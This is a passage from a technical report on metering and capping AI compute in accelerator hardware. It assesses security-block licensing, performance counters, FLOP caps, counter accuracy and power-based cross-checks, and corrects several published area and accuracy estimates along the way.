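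Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would consider a burden significant at 1–2 per cent of cost in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations require the hardware, and 20 per cent if there is high-level support for it. Nobody can say which of these limits FlexHEG would meet until someone measures the delay on a real cluster.

### Embedded security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, starts from the problem that an attacker who defeats a single guard has the whole chip. The proposed solution is to have thousands of guards. Each security block controls a small piece of logic that the chip needs in order to function, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. The block disables that logic unless it has recently received permission:

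1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number, and the chip sends it to an authoriser such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block raises its allowance by a fixed amount.
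5. The allowance falls by one each time the block's logic does its job. At zero, the logic stops.

Each licence is valid for only one nonce, so the owner cannot use it twice. The block checks signatures but never makes them, so it holds no secret that a thief could extract.

This works only if every useful path through the chip passes through a security block, which Petrie proposes to check by auditing the layout. The chipmaker must also cooperate from the design stage, because nobody can add the blocks to a finished chip. Finally, the authoriser must handle many messages. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per chip, but that corresponds to a chip with several hundred blocks. A chip with ten thousand blocks would send out 160 kilobytes, and a fleet of 100,000 such chips would need a billion signatures at each renewal. Petrie recognises that owners of isolated data centres may worry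 about random-looking data leaving the building, and sending more of it would make that worry harder to dismiss.

### Checking the area estimate

Petrie argues that the blocks would take up very little of the chip. The signature-checking circuit dominates each block, and Petrie cites a compact design with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate this makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100:

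40,000 × 10,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors

4 × 10⁸ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 0.5 per cent

The arithmetic is correct, but it treats a share of the transistors as a share of the area. Memory arrays pack transistors more tightly than logic does, and a GPU contains a lot of memory, so the blocks would probably take up somewhat more than 0.5 per cent of the die.

The 9,000 gates also leave little room for working memory. The circuit checks signatures made with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme. With the usual 256-bit keys, it must hold around ten 256-bit numbers at once, or 2,560 bits. This takes about 15,000 transistors in the densest ordinary memory cells, which use six transistors per bit. In registers, which use about 20 per bit, it takes about 51,000, more than Petrie allows for the entire block. The cited figure must therefore exclude the memory, assume a dense memory array, or use shorter, less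 secure keys. A cautious designer would allow for the memory separately.

Countermeasures against attacks add more circuitry. An attacker can disturb a chip's voltage at the right instant to make a check give the wrong answer. Petrie's defences against such faults include duplicate allowance counters and circuits that detect voltage glitches, both small compared with the signature circuit. Duplicating the signature check as well, so that one induced error could not approve a false licence, would roughly double the block's size. This version needs no extra circuitry to stop secrets leaking through power use or radio emissions, since the block has no secrets. The rows below the first are estimates based on the transistor counts above.

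| Contents of each block | Transistors per block | Share of an H100's transistors, 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie's estimate | 40,000 | 0.5% |
| With separate dense memory | 55,000 | 0.7% |
| With memory in registers | 91,000 | 1.1% |
| With memory in registers, everything duplicated | 182,000 | 2.3% |

Petrie also describes a variant that uses AES with a secret key stored on the chip and does need protection against leakage. Petrie gives the area of a protected AES core as 20 square micrometres on a 40 nm process, which is too small to be right. Nvidia's 40 nm Fermi GPU of 2010 had about 3 billion transistors on 529 square millimetres, or nearly six per square micrometre, so 20 square micrometres would hold about 110 transistors at that density. AES works on 128 bits at a time, and just storing those bits takes 768 transistors in the densest ordinary memory cells.

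A dropped factor of a thousand would explain the figure. An area of 20,000 square micrometres would hold around 110,000 transistors, which is plausible for a protected AES core. Ten thousand such cores would use 1.4 per cent of an H100's transistors, so Petrie's claim that tens of thousands would fit in less than 1 per cent of the die would be wrong.

None of these corrections makes the blocks too big to build. The largest figure in the table is only a few per cent of the chip, and a chip with 1,000 blocks would need a tenth as much. It may be harder to fit thousands of blocks into a layout where signals have to arrive on time. Petrie accepts that the blocks could complicate the physical design, and that a flaw in one could stop an honest owner from using the chip.

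### Why a usage allowance is not a meter reading

A security block counts uses of the circuit it controls, not the chip's FLOP. Its allowance falls by one for each packet of data if it controls a routing switch, or for each addition if it controls an adder. The design has no step that converts these counts into FLOP or combines the thousands of separate allowances into a total for the chip. Every allowance also returns to zero when the power goes off. This prevents a restarted chip from running without a new licence, but it leaves no lasting record of use, which a meter needs.

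The nearest thing to a total is the authoriser's list of the licences it has issued. If a block receives permission for a billion operations and the chip restarts after 600 million, the unused 400 million are lost, but the list still shows a billion. The list therefore gives an upper limit on what each block did, which could be useful to an inspector, but the limit is in the block's own operations and not in FLOP.

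An owner can also save up permission by leaving a chip switched on but idle. Petrie and colleagues noticed the same problem with FlexHEG licences that expire after a set number of clock cycles, and suggested usage reports as a possible remedy. A licensing system of this kind may therefore need a separate meter.

Petrie proposes as future work that the blocks could sign statements about the computations they have allowed, which together would form a log spread across the chip. This would be much closer to metering, but it would need storage that survives a loss of power, a way to convert each block's operations into FLOP, and a way to merge thousands of logs. The paper does not design any of these.

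### FLOP caps

Policy proposals often include a limit on compute without specifying the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes "tamper-proof FLOP caps" as part of a system for pausing AI development worldwide. A chip would monitor its own FLOP and, at a set threshold, shut down or block further operations. The monitor could be part of the chip or a secure module added later.

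A FLOP cap is a rule for a meter to enforce, so someone has to build the meter first. In their comparison of mechanisms, Al Ramiah and colleagues describe FLOP caps as dependent on the development of FlexHEG and give both the same difficulty and research time. They nevertheless rate the caps' resistance to tampering as high, which can only describe the intended design. In their abstract they go further, arguing that "credible mechanisms already exist". The mechanism they consider quick to deploy is offline licensing through firmware, and they rate its resistance to tampering as low.

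Al Ramiah and colleagues also recognise that a developer could split a large training run into smaller ones that each stay under the cap. A cap on individual chips has an even simpler weakness, which is that a developer could use more chips. If each chip may perform 10²¹ FLOP, 10,000 chips could together reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100,000 could reach 10²⁶. An H100 used only to answer customers' questions would hit the same cap in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A cap per chip restricts a training run only if the regulator also knows how many chips the developer has and can tell which of them worked together.

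### How the readiness ratings came about

Ansari gives all three metering designs a single rating, "requires R&D", which corresponds to levels 2 and 3 on the technology readiness scale. The scale runs from 1 for a basic concept to 9 for a system in regular use. Ansari reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026, based each rating on the most advanced publicly documented version, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

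Ansari also cites Barnett and colleagues, who rate on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" and note that no working prototypes exist. They rate periodic inspections of data centres as highly ready because no technical obstacle prevents them. The two low ratings do not independently confirm each other, since Ansari drew on Barnett and colleagues and both ratings rest largely on the lack of a prototype.

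Petrie and colleagues are more optimistic about their own proposal. They are confident that some version of FlexHEG is technically feasible, but unsure whether it can be secure enough without raising the accelerator's price or reducing its performance too much. This is compatible with a low readiness rating, because a feasible design can still need years of engineering.

A single rating for metering is also misleading because some parts are much closer to ready than others. The H100 already ships with signing hardware and performance counters. A sealed enclosure that can cool an H100 and inspect its traffic at full speed is much further off, though a meter may not need all of those features.

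### Which design to build on

Ansari recommends adapted counters for near-term domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and guarantee processors in enclosures for international verification. A guarantee processor also needs a reliable source of counts, so the two designs have more in common than this division suggests.

| | Adapted counters | FlexHEG | Security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Arithmetic, or activity from which software estimates it | Instructions, traffic and the accelerator's own metrics | Permission left in each block |
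| Total for the chip | Yes, if firmware or new logic keeps one | Yes, if it has a trustworthy count | No |
| Use on existing chips | Possibly, by firmware update | Possibly, by retrofit | No |
| Main thing to trust | The manufacturer's counters and firmware | The enclosure, the guarantee processor and its inputs | The chip layout and the authoriser |
| Largest unknown | Accuracy under attempts to cheat | Speed cost and physical security | Effort of fitting blocks into the layout |

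For a new chip, the most promising meter combines dedicated counters beside the tensor cores with a small guarantee processor on the same die. The guarantee processor would collect the counts, add them up, and store and sign the total. It would not need to sit in the path of the accelerator's traffic, since the verifier needs only a few hundred bytes of totals once a day. The meter would therefore avoid FlexHEG's slowdown, which comes from inspecting and controlling traffic and has not been measured. However, it could not stop a forbidden program or identify which training run an operation belonged to. Governments that also want an off-switch could add security blocks, but these would not help measure compute.

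The enclosure should depend on who the adversary is. For domestic reporting, protection within the chip and the threat of fines may be enough. A treaty verifier would want at least a tamper-evident seal around the chip. It would want a tamper-responding seal only if the treaty also restricts future use.

Nobody can add circuits to the A100, H100 and Blackwell chips that data centres already own. The data centres could install new firmware that reads the existing counters, or fit an external guard, but either count would be based on signals that Nvidia did not design for metering. Chinese manufacturers still developing accelerators at 7 nm, by contrast, could put dedicated counters into their next design.

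## Counting operations on a 5–7 nm chip

The dedicated counters in such a meter would sit where the chip does its matrix arithmetic. An H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the repeated units that run programs. Each contains four tensor cores and some slower general-purpose arithmetic units, so the chip has 528 tensor cores to count. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, show where the chip's advertised speed comes from. The tensor cores in one multiprocessor together perform 4,096 16-bit FLOP per clock cycle, and their clock runs at up to 1,830 MHz:

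132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10⁹ ≈ 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s

### From an event signal to a chip total

A hardware count starts with an event signal, a wire that carries a 1 for one clock cycle whenever a chosen event happens. An adder and a small register next to the tensor core count these pulses. The count is kept locally because running hundreds of fast signals to one place would waste wiring and power. At regular intervals, a controller reads every local register and adds each one's increase since the last reading to a total for the chip.

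Nvidia's GPUs already contain small processors that could collect the counts. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each GPU has 10 to 40 of them, some of which make up a management unit with access to the whole chip.

The designer still has to choose which event to count. It could be a completed matrix instruction, a clock cycle in which the tensor cores are busy, or a single multiplication or addition.

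### Completed matrix instructions

Each tensor-core instruction multiplies two small matrices. The largest 16-bit instruction on an H100 multiplies a 64 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 256 one. This takes 2 × 64 × 256 × 16 = 524,288 FLOP and occupies a multiprocessor's tensor cores for 128 cycles. The H100 also supports an instruction from the previous GPU generation that multiplies a 16 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 8 one, which takes only 4,096 FLOP.

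Simply counting instructions could therefore give a total that is wrong by a factor of 128. For each instruction, the counter has to add a weight that depends on the matrix shapes and number format. Both are part of the instruction, so a small look-up table could supply the weight.

Software developers already use a rough version of this method. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small devices, multiplied a profiler's tensor figures by 2,048 to estimate FLOP on an RTX 3090 GPU. A 16 × 8 × 16 instruction performs 2,048 multiply-adds, but a 16 × 8 × 8 instruction performs half as many, so a single factor is right only for software that uses only one instruction shape.

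Changes in clock speed do not affect this count, since an instruction performs the same arithmetic however long it takes. Software divides a large matrix into tiles and fills incomplete tiles at the edges with zeros. The tensor cores multiply these zeros like any other numbers, which raises the count. If a result has 4,100 rows and 4,100 columns and the tiles measure 128 × 128, the software rounds both dimensions up to 4,224, and the chip performs 6 per cent more arithmetic than the formula 2mnk gives. Recent software also groups tiles into clusters and rounds up to whole clusters. If each cluster is two tiles high, the number of rows rises to 4,352 and the excess to 9 per cent.

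Pedersen and colleagues measured the excess on the H100 and the GB200, a Blackwell product. For square matrices with at least 4,096 rows, it averaged 2–3 per cent (at worst about 9 per cent) when the number of rows was a multiple of 128, and about 5 per cent (at worst about 12 per cent) otherwise. With fewer than 512 rows, it could exceed 50 per cent, though large models rarely use such small matrices.

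A treaty meter should count this padding, because the chip executed those operations. A company reporting model FLOP would have to explain why its figure is a few per cent below the meter's. Padding can only raise the count, so it doesn't help an owner who wants to hide work.

### Cycles in which the tensor cores are active

It takes a simpler circuit to count the cycles in which the tensor cores are working, and Nvidia's monitoring tools already report the result as a fraction of all cycles. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilisation from it:

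utilisation ≈ active fraction × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The clock speed matters because the chip lowers it to limit heat and power. Nvidia's *Profiling*, the documentation for its data-centre monitoring software, includes an example in which a test program on an A100 keeps the tensor cores active for about 93 per cent of cycles but performs about 253 TFLOP/s, or 81 per cent of the chip's peak of 312. A clock running at about 1,230 MHz instead of the maximum 1,410 would explain the difference between the two percentages. Multiplying the active fraction by the peak rate would overestimate the arithmetic by 15 per cent.

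Clock speed is hard to measure accurately because these tools average tensor activity over an interval but report the clock at a single instant. During one long matrix multiplication on an H100, Pedersen and colleagues recorded speeds from 1,201 to 1,558 MHz, with a mean of 1,352. A single reading could therefore be 15 per cent too high. These errors mostly cancel over time. In a 50-minute test on a GB200 with a reading every 30 seconds, utilisation was about 55 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval no wider than ±0.22 percentage points.

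Using the wrong maximum clock speed causes an error that does not cancel. Most of an H100's multiprocessor circuitry can run at 1,980 MHz, but the tensor cores reach only 1,830 MHz in the formats common in AI. Dividing by 1,980 and then multiplying by the published 989 TFLOP/s gives an estimate 7.6 per cent too low. Nvidia has published no separate tensor-core clock speed for the GB200.

A purpose-built meter could avoid these problems by adding up active cycles instead of converting them to a fraction, but it would still not record the number format. An active cycle in one multiprocessor represents 4,096 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and 8,192 in 8-bit. An H100 whose tensor cores are active 40 per cent of the time at full clock speed performs 396 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 792 in 8-bit, and 528 if it does half of its FLOP in each. The meter would have to record the format along with each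 cycle, and a circuit that can do this has much of what it needs to count weighted instructions.

### Individual operations and other arithmetic units

The most literal meter would count every multiplication and addition separately. An H100 tensor core performs 512 multiply-adds per cycle in 16-bit arithmetic. Counting only those with non-zero inputs would mean adding up 512 one-bit signals every cycle, which takes about 500 one-bit adders, or roughly 14,000 transistors. The chip has room for them, but they would add a lot of fast wiring to one of its most crowded areas. The count would also depend on the data, because the circuit would leave out zeros in the model as well as padding. A weighted instruction count gives the number of executed operations without the extra adders or the dependence on data.

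Counting individual operations makes more sense in the general-purpose units. One instruction there performs the same operation for up to 32 parallel threads, and the program can switch some of them off. The counter only has to add the number of active threads.

These units do little of the arithmetic in ordinary training. Pedersen and colleagues cite a finding that matrix multiplication makes up 99.8 per cent of the FLOP in one common type of transformer layer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that put the share for language models at over 90 per cent. A meter on the tensor cores alone would meet the 1 per cent limit on under-reading suggested for treaties if the true share is 99.8 per cent, but not if it is nearer 90.

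Metering the general-purpose units too removes this doubt, and it is already desirable as a guard against evasion. Nvidia's existing activity signal for 32-bit arithmetic is poorly suited to this because it also registers integer instructions, which programs constantly use to calculate memory addresses.

A new chip generation can also add a pipeline that an old counter does not cover. Nvidia's profiler has separate activity counters for a "Tensor" pipeline and a "TC" pipeline, which execute different matrix instructions, according to descriptions quoted in a question on the company's developer forum. A meter connected to only one pipeline would miss all the work in the other.

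### How wide the registers must be

A count of single FLOP soon outgrows 64 bits, and five years at an H100's 16-bit peak, or 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, would take 78. Counting in larger units reduces the width:

| One count represents | Counts per second at peak | Time before 64 bits overflow | Bits needed for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 5.2 hours | 78 |
| 512 FLOP | 1.9 × 10¹² | 110 days | 69 |
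| 4,096 FLOP (one 16 × 8 × 16 instruction) | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 years | 66 |
| 524,288 FLOP (one 64 × 256 × 16 instruction) | 1.9 × 10⁹ | about 300 years | 59 |

The counting unit should be small enough for every instruction to add a whole number. The last row's unit of 524,288 FLOP is too large, because a register using it could not record a smaller instruction exactly. The smallest matrix instructions use 64-bit arithmetic and perform 512 FLOP. In units of 512 FLOP, the treaty specification's range of 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations needs 72 bits, more than a 64-bit total can hold. An 80-bit total would leave plenty of room.

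The local registers can be much narrower because the controller reads them often. One H100 tensor core at its 16-bit peak performs 1.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 3.7 billion counts per second if each count represents 512 FLOP. At that rate, a 40-bit register would wrap to zero about every five minutes. If the controller reads it once a second and subtracts the previous reading, it gets the right increase even when the register has wrapped in between. If the controller waited more than five minutes between readings, it would miss a full cycle, so the register should set a permanent error flag if the controller doesn't read it in time.

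Collecting the readings would add little load to the chip. Five 40-bit registers on each of 528 tensor cores hold about 13 kilobytes in total, which the controller would read once a second.

### How much area the counters need

An allowance of 5,000 transistors for each tensor core gives:

528 × 5,000 = 2.64 × 10⁶ transistors

2.64 × 10⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.003 per cent of an H100

The allowance is an assumption, but it is about the right size. At 20 transistors per bit, five 40-bit registers take 4,000 transistors, and the 40-bit adder they share takes about 1,100 more. Five registers could hold separate totals for 16-bit, 8-bit floating-point, 8-bit integer and 64-bit arithmetic, and for TF32, Nvidia's faster substitute for 32-bit arithmetic. Blackwell's 4-bit mode would need a sixth register.

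A real design would add the look-up table of weights, spare bits to correct memory errors, and counters for the general-purpose units. Even ten times the allowance would be 0.03 per cent of the chip's transistors, compared with 0.5 to 2.3 per cent for ten thousand of Petrie's security blocks.

### What existing tools report

Nvidia's monitoring software reports averages once a second by default, and at most ten times a second. Some measurements share the same counting hardware, so the software samples them in turn. On a T4, an older data-centre GPU, it can measure tensor activity and 32-bit arithmetic together, but has to alternate between that pair and 16-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores. These gaps don't matter for finding slow code, but a cheat could hide operations in them. The software also returns blanks when an administrator pauses collection to run another tool.

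The newer monitoring interface that Wassermann and colleagues describe takes two snapshots at least 100 milliseconds apart and calculates the metrics for the time between them. They observed no interference with other profiling tools. A meter could use the same method, with the verifier subtracting one signed total from the next.

Nvidia's developer profiler, Nsight Compute, provides more detail than either monitoring tool. Pedersen and colleagues used it to read the number of tensor operations that a matrix multiplication executed in a particular format, so the H100 can supply the data for format-specific counts.

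The profiler is unsuitable for continuous metering, though, because it slows programs down and may have to run the same code several times to collect everything the user requests. Some of its other figures are only samples. Nvidia's *Profiling Guide* describes periodic sampling of why threads are waiting, and according to another discussion on the developer forum, one sampling mode gives tensor activity only as an average or maximum percentage.

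AMD's MI200 accelerators, made at 6 nm, have profiler counters that record matrix operations by number format in units of 512, which is close to what a meter needs. Routine monitoring is less detailed. *DCGM Metrics*, which lists the measurements collected by the Omnia cluster-management toolkit, includes AMD utilisation only as a percentage over the sampling interval.

The available counters also vary between products. The Jetson boards in *Pagoda* did not support all the measurements the study needed, so the study used a desktop GPU for them. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) had to replace one of its indicators because a Blackwell workstation card lacked the corresponding counter. A regulation that named a particular Nvidia counter could become unworkable with the next generation of chips.

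### How accurate GPU counters are

Pedersen and colleagues, who all work at Nvidia, ran the most thorough recent test of a GPU counter as a measure of arithmetic. They timed 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes and compared the true utilisation with the estimate from tensor activity and clock speed. They then corrected the estimate for padding, using the operation counts from Nsight Compute. These are the mean absolute errors, in percentage points of utilisation:

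| Chip and format | Uncorrected | Corrected for padding |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 1.21 | 1.15 |

The corrected column matters most for a meter of executed operations because it removes the difference between useful and executed arithmetic. On the H100, tensor activity tracked executed 16-bit and 8-bit operations almost perfectly. On the GB200, the estimate stayed about one percentage point too low, which Pedersen and colleagues attribute to the overhead of sampling the counters 10,000 times a second. One percentage point is at least 1 per cent of any reading, so this error alone would use up the suggested treaty limit. A counter that accumulates continuously might avoid the problem, but nobody has published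 a test of one.

The operation counts themselves look even better. For one family of Nvidia's matrix software, Pedersen and colleagues could calculate from the tile sizes exactly how many FLOP the chip should execute. The profiler's count was within 1,000 FLOP of that number in every case they tested. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so an error of 1,000 would be less than one part in a hundred million.

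The results from real training are harder to interpret. Across 608 jobs on H100s, average utilisation was 25.0 per cent according to the counters and 25.1 per cent according to the training software. For individual jobs, the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of mean utilisation.

Pedersen and colleagues traced some of the largest differences to the software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54 per cent utilisation while the counters showed 26 per cent, because the software used the wrong formula for the model's design. In a run on 256 GB200 chips, the software reported 26 per cent and the counters showed 34 per cent. The software had left out recomputed activations, and including them raised its figure to 33 per cent.

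The paper concludes that large disagreements consistently came from the software's formulas, but its data only partly supports this. Correcting the formula for the 288-GPU job lowered the software's figure to 18 per cent, which left the counters reading 39 per cent higher. Padding or recomputation might explain some of that gap. In another 48 jobs, on 16 GPUs each, the two figures differed by an average of 12 percentage points, and the paper does not explain why.

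Monitoring tools can also return impossible values. A user on Nvidia's forum reported dividing a GPU into two partitions and running a standard test program. The monitoring software showed one partition's multiprocessors as active 129 per cent of the time. This is a single report, and the fault may lie in the software that divides active cycles by total cycles, but a meter would have to handle partitions correctly.

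### Lessons from processor counters

Counters in ordinary processors have a longer record of independent testing. In *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (2021), an extended version of a 2013 paper, Weaver, Terpstra and Moore wrote a test program whose instructions they could count by inspection. They ran it ten times on each of eleven types of x86-64 processor, the family in most PCs and servers. Most of the event counts they examined either varied between runs or were too high by a fixed amount.

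One cause of miscounts was the hardware interrupt, in which the processor briefly stops its work to deal with a timer or another device. Each interrupt raised many of the counts by one. Some processors also counted certain instructions twice or missed them. On one Intel server chip, the count of a common class of floating-point instructions varied by about 0.9 per cent from run to run, while three AMD chips counted exactly 15.8 million every time.

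Differences in how processors define an event caused far larger gaps between counts. Running the same program, the multiplication counter read about 600,000 on one Intel processor and 70 million on an AMD processor. Both counters may have worked as designed, because they register multiplications at different stages of execution and in different units. Weaver and colleagues also note that manufacturers do not guarantee the accuracy of their counters.

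*HPCCFA* (2026) uses processor counters to check that a program has followed its expected path. It relies only on counts that repeat exactly, and it assumes that the number of completed instructions is one of them. That assumption would fail on x86-64 processors, though Weaver and colleagues found more consistent counts on other processor families.

Tensor cores don't handle interrupts, so they should avoid the most common of these faults. A similar fault could still occur if the meter counted a matrix instruction and the chip then had to restart it after a memory error. Counting instructions when they finish, not when they start, would prevent this. The manufacturer should also publish an exact definition of each event the meter counts, so that others can write test programs for which the correct count is known.

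### Requirements for a secure meter

O'Gara and colleagues list what a secure meter should be able to record: arithmetic operations, total instructions, tensor-core use, memory transfers and data leaving the chip. They would allow a reset only in special circumstances, such as a licence renewal. Other secure parts of the chip must be able to read the meter, and nobody should be able to alter a reading in transit. The list includes no accuracy target.

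Metering compute requires only some of these measurements. Operation totals by format would be enough for a compute limit, and active cycles would provide a simple check on those totals, since the tensor cores have a maximum number of operations per cycle. Memory and network traffic would help an inspector tell training from other work, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that giving a monitor access to more of the chip increases the risk of leaking confidential information.

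The exception for resets is also avoidable. An 80-bit total would not overflow during the chip's lifetime, so the meter needs no reset command. At a licence renewal, the regulator could record the current total and measure the next allowance from there.

### What the process makes easy and what needs redesign

Manufacturing at 5–7 nm poses no obstacle to counting. The A100 and H100 already contain counters that run at the speed of their tensor cores, and the extra registers would use only a few thousandths of a per cent of the transistors.

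A meter would still need a different design around the existing counters. Engineers built them for optional use, so software can choose which events to record and when. Monfared and colleagues note that a privileged host computer can also reset, forge or suppress the results. In a meter, the circuit would fix which events are counted, and counting would start before the chip accepted its first program. Each format's total would need its own register so that all formats could be counted at the same time.

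A chip that switches off idle sections to save energy would erase their local registers, so it would have to collect the counts first. The chipmaker would also have to show auditors that every circuit able to multiply matrices at useful speed has a counter attached, because omitting a pipeline would reduce the meter's accuracy far more than any rounding error.

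## Checking the count against known workloads, power and timing

An auditor who studies a chip's design can still miss a miswired counter, so someone also has to test finished chips. No working meter exists yet, but the methods engineers use to test GPU counters and power sensors suggest how an evaluator could test one. Some of these methods could also help a verifier check a meter once it is installed in someone else's data centre.

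### Multiplications of known size

The evaluator would start with a matrix multiplication whose exact operation count is known. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP. Both dimensions are multiples of the usual tile sizes, so the software adds no padding. A million repetitions make 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would take an H100 about 26 minutes at 70 per cent of its 16-bit peak. The meter's total should rise by exactly the calculated amount.

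The evaluator needs open software for this. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) describe Nvidia's proprietary matrix libraries as black boxes. They used the open-source library CUTLASS for their measurements.

The evaluator also needs proof that the chip did the work, because firmware designed to cheat could skip a multiplication whose answer it had stored. Fresh random matrices prevent this, and Freivalds' algorithm, which Monfared and colleagues use in one of their timing probes, checks the product without repeating the multiplication. To test whether C = AB, the evaluator picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so ten rounds leave at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing the error. Each round takes about 6n² FLOP, compared with 2n³ for the full multiplication,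 so for n = 8,192, ten rounds take less than 0.4 per cent as many FLOP. GPUs round their results, so the comparison has to allow a small tolerance.

After this baseline, the evaluator would change one condition at a time:

| Condition | Correct behaviour | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix shape, including sizes just above a tile boundary | Count rises by the padded size | Wrong weight for an instruction shape |
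| Number format, alone and mixed | Each total rises by its own share | Operations added to the wrong total |
| Clock speed | No effect on the count | Meter that infers operations from time |
| Temperature, from a cold start to the point where the chip slows itself | No effect | Counting circuit that fails at extremes |
| Data values, from all zeros to random | No effect | Counter that skips zeros |
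| Sleep, partitioning and interrupted programs | No operations lost or counted twice | Registers erased before the controller reads them |
| Copying memory without doing arithmetic | Totals stay still | Event signal connected to the wrong instruction |

For each condition, the evaluator should report the bias (the average error) separately from the spread (how much repeated readings vary). Pooling the conditions would hide some faults. A meter that read 3 per cent high in 16-bit arithmetic and 3 per cent low in 8-bit could show no bias on a mixed test, and an owner would have a reason to train in 8-bit to get a lower count. The certified error should therefore be the largest bias in any format or condition.

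A digital counter should also give the same total on every chip that runs the same instructions. Any difference between chips points to a defect, and the evaluator can test a random sample to estimate how common defects are. If 300 randomly chosen chips all pass, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the batch would fail.

Real training and inference come last because their true counts are harder to establish. A formula for the whole model is a poor reference, as Nvidia's engineers found when their training software misreported utilisation. Logging the shape of every matrix multiplication the software requests and adding up the padded sizes would be better. Inference needs its own test because a model answering one user produces one token at a time, which makes the matrices very narrow. Padding can then exceed the useful arithmetic, or the software may move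 the work to the general-purpose units, whose counters also need testing.

### Why energy per operation varies

These tests show whether the design works, but they don't protect against the owner altering a meter later. A verifier would want a second measurement from chips in daily use. Electricity use is an obvious candidate because all arithmetic consumes power, but the energy per operation varies.

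Xie (2022), in *Intelligent Circuit Design and Implementation with Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation, sets out the basic physics. Each time a gate or wire in a chip switches, it uses energy of about

½CV²

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Adding this up over everything that switches gives most of the power a busy chip uses. Some current also leaks through the transistors when nothing switches, and the amount depends on their temperature.

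Because the formula squares the voltage, lowering it by 10 per cent cuts switching energy by 19 per cent. GPUs usually lower their voltage when they slow their clock, so the same multiplication can take less energy at a lower speed. Measurements in Nvidia's conference slides, *Energy Efficiency GTC* (2024), show that the H100 draws less power at lower clock speeds, and that the size of the reduction depends on the application.

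The number format can matter even more. If an H100 drew its full 700 watts at peak speed in both formats, it would use 0.71 picojoules per FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.35 in 8-bit.

Power also depends on the numbers in the matrices. Gregersen and colleagues repeatedly multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on an A100, changing only their contents. Within each number format, the running time stayed constant to within microseconds, but power varied by up to 38 per cent. It fell when they sorted the values, replaced some with zeros, drew them from a small set or, in floating-point formats, raised their average. The likely reason, which they present as a hypothesis, is that similar numbers cause fewer bits to switch. They found the same trends on a V100 and an H100.

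These effects do not follow a simple rule. Adding zeros to already sorted matrices increased power at first. Changing the spread of the random values made no significant difference, so power may vary less with ordinary training data than it did between the extremes in the experiment.

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found an even larger difference, of up to 67 per cent, for 64-bit arithmetic on an A100. The gap between random and fixed matrix values was 159 watts in their measurements. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which summarises the experiment, the chip reached 19.4 TFLOP/s with fixed values and 18.6 with random ones. Together these figures imply about 237 watts for fixed values and 396 for random ones:

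237 W ÷ (19.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s) ≈ 12 picojoules per FLOP

396 W ÷ (18.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s) ≈ 21 picojoules per FLOP

The same energy was therefore enough for about 1.7 times as many operations on the fixed values. This is an extreme case, because nobody trains a model on constant matrices and AI training hardly uses 64-bit arithmetic.

Power draw also varies between individual chips. Gregersen and colleagues saw it shift by up to 10 watts, about 3 per cent of their A100's 300-watt limit, when their cloud provider gave them a different virtual machine. They attribute the shift to manufacturing differences between GPUs.

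Power is also a weaker guide to speed when a chip is working hard. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) reports that power rose with matrix size and then levelled off, perhaps because the GPU had reached its power limit and slowed its clock. At that limit, two workloads can draw the same power while doing arithmetic at different rates. *CompPow* (2026) calls the relationship between computing speed and the power of a GPU's compute dies "good (yet loose)".

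### What GPU power sensors measure

Most Nvidia GPUs already have a power sensor on the circuit board. The current passes through a small shunt resistor, and a monitoring chip calculates the current from the voltage across it. In *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adámek and Armour tested these sensors on more than 70 GPUs. For the roughly 20 GPUs they could physically reach, they also placed an external meter between the power supply and the card and took 5,000 readings per second.

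Nvidia claimed in its documentation that the readings were accurate to ±5 watts. Yang and colleagues found that the error was instead proportional to the power drawn, usually within ±5 per cent, which would be 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700. They attribute the error to variation in the shunt resistors. Each sensor's readings were almost perfectly linear, so calibrating each card once against an external meter could remove nearly all of the error.

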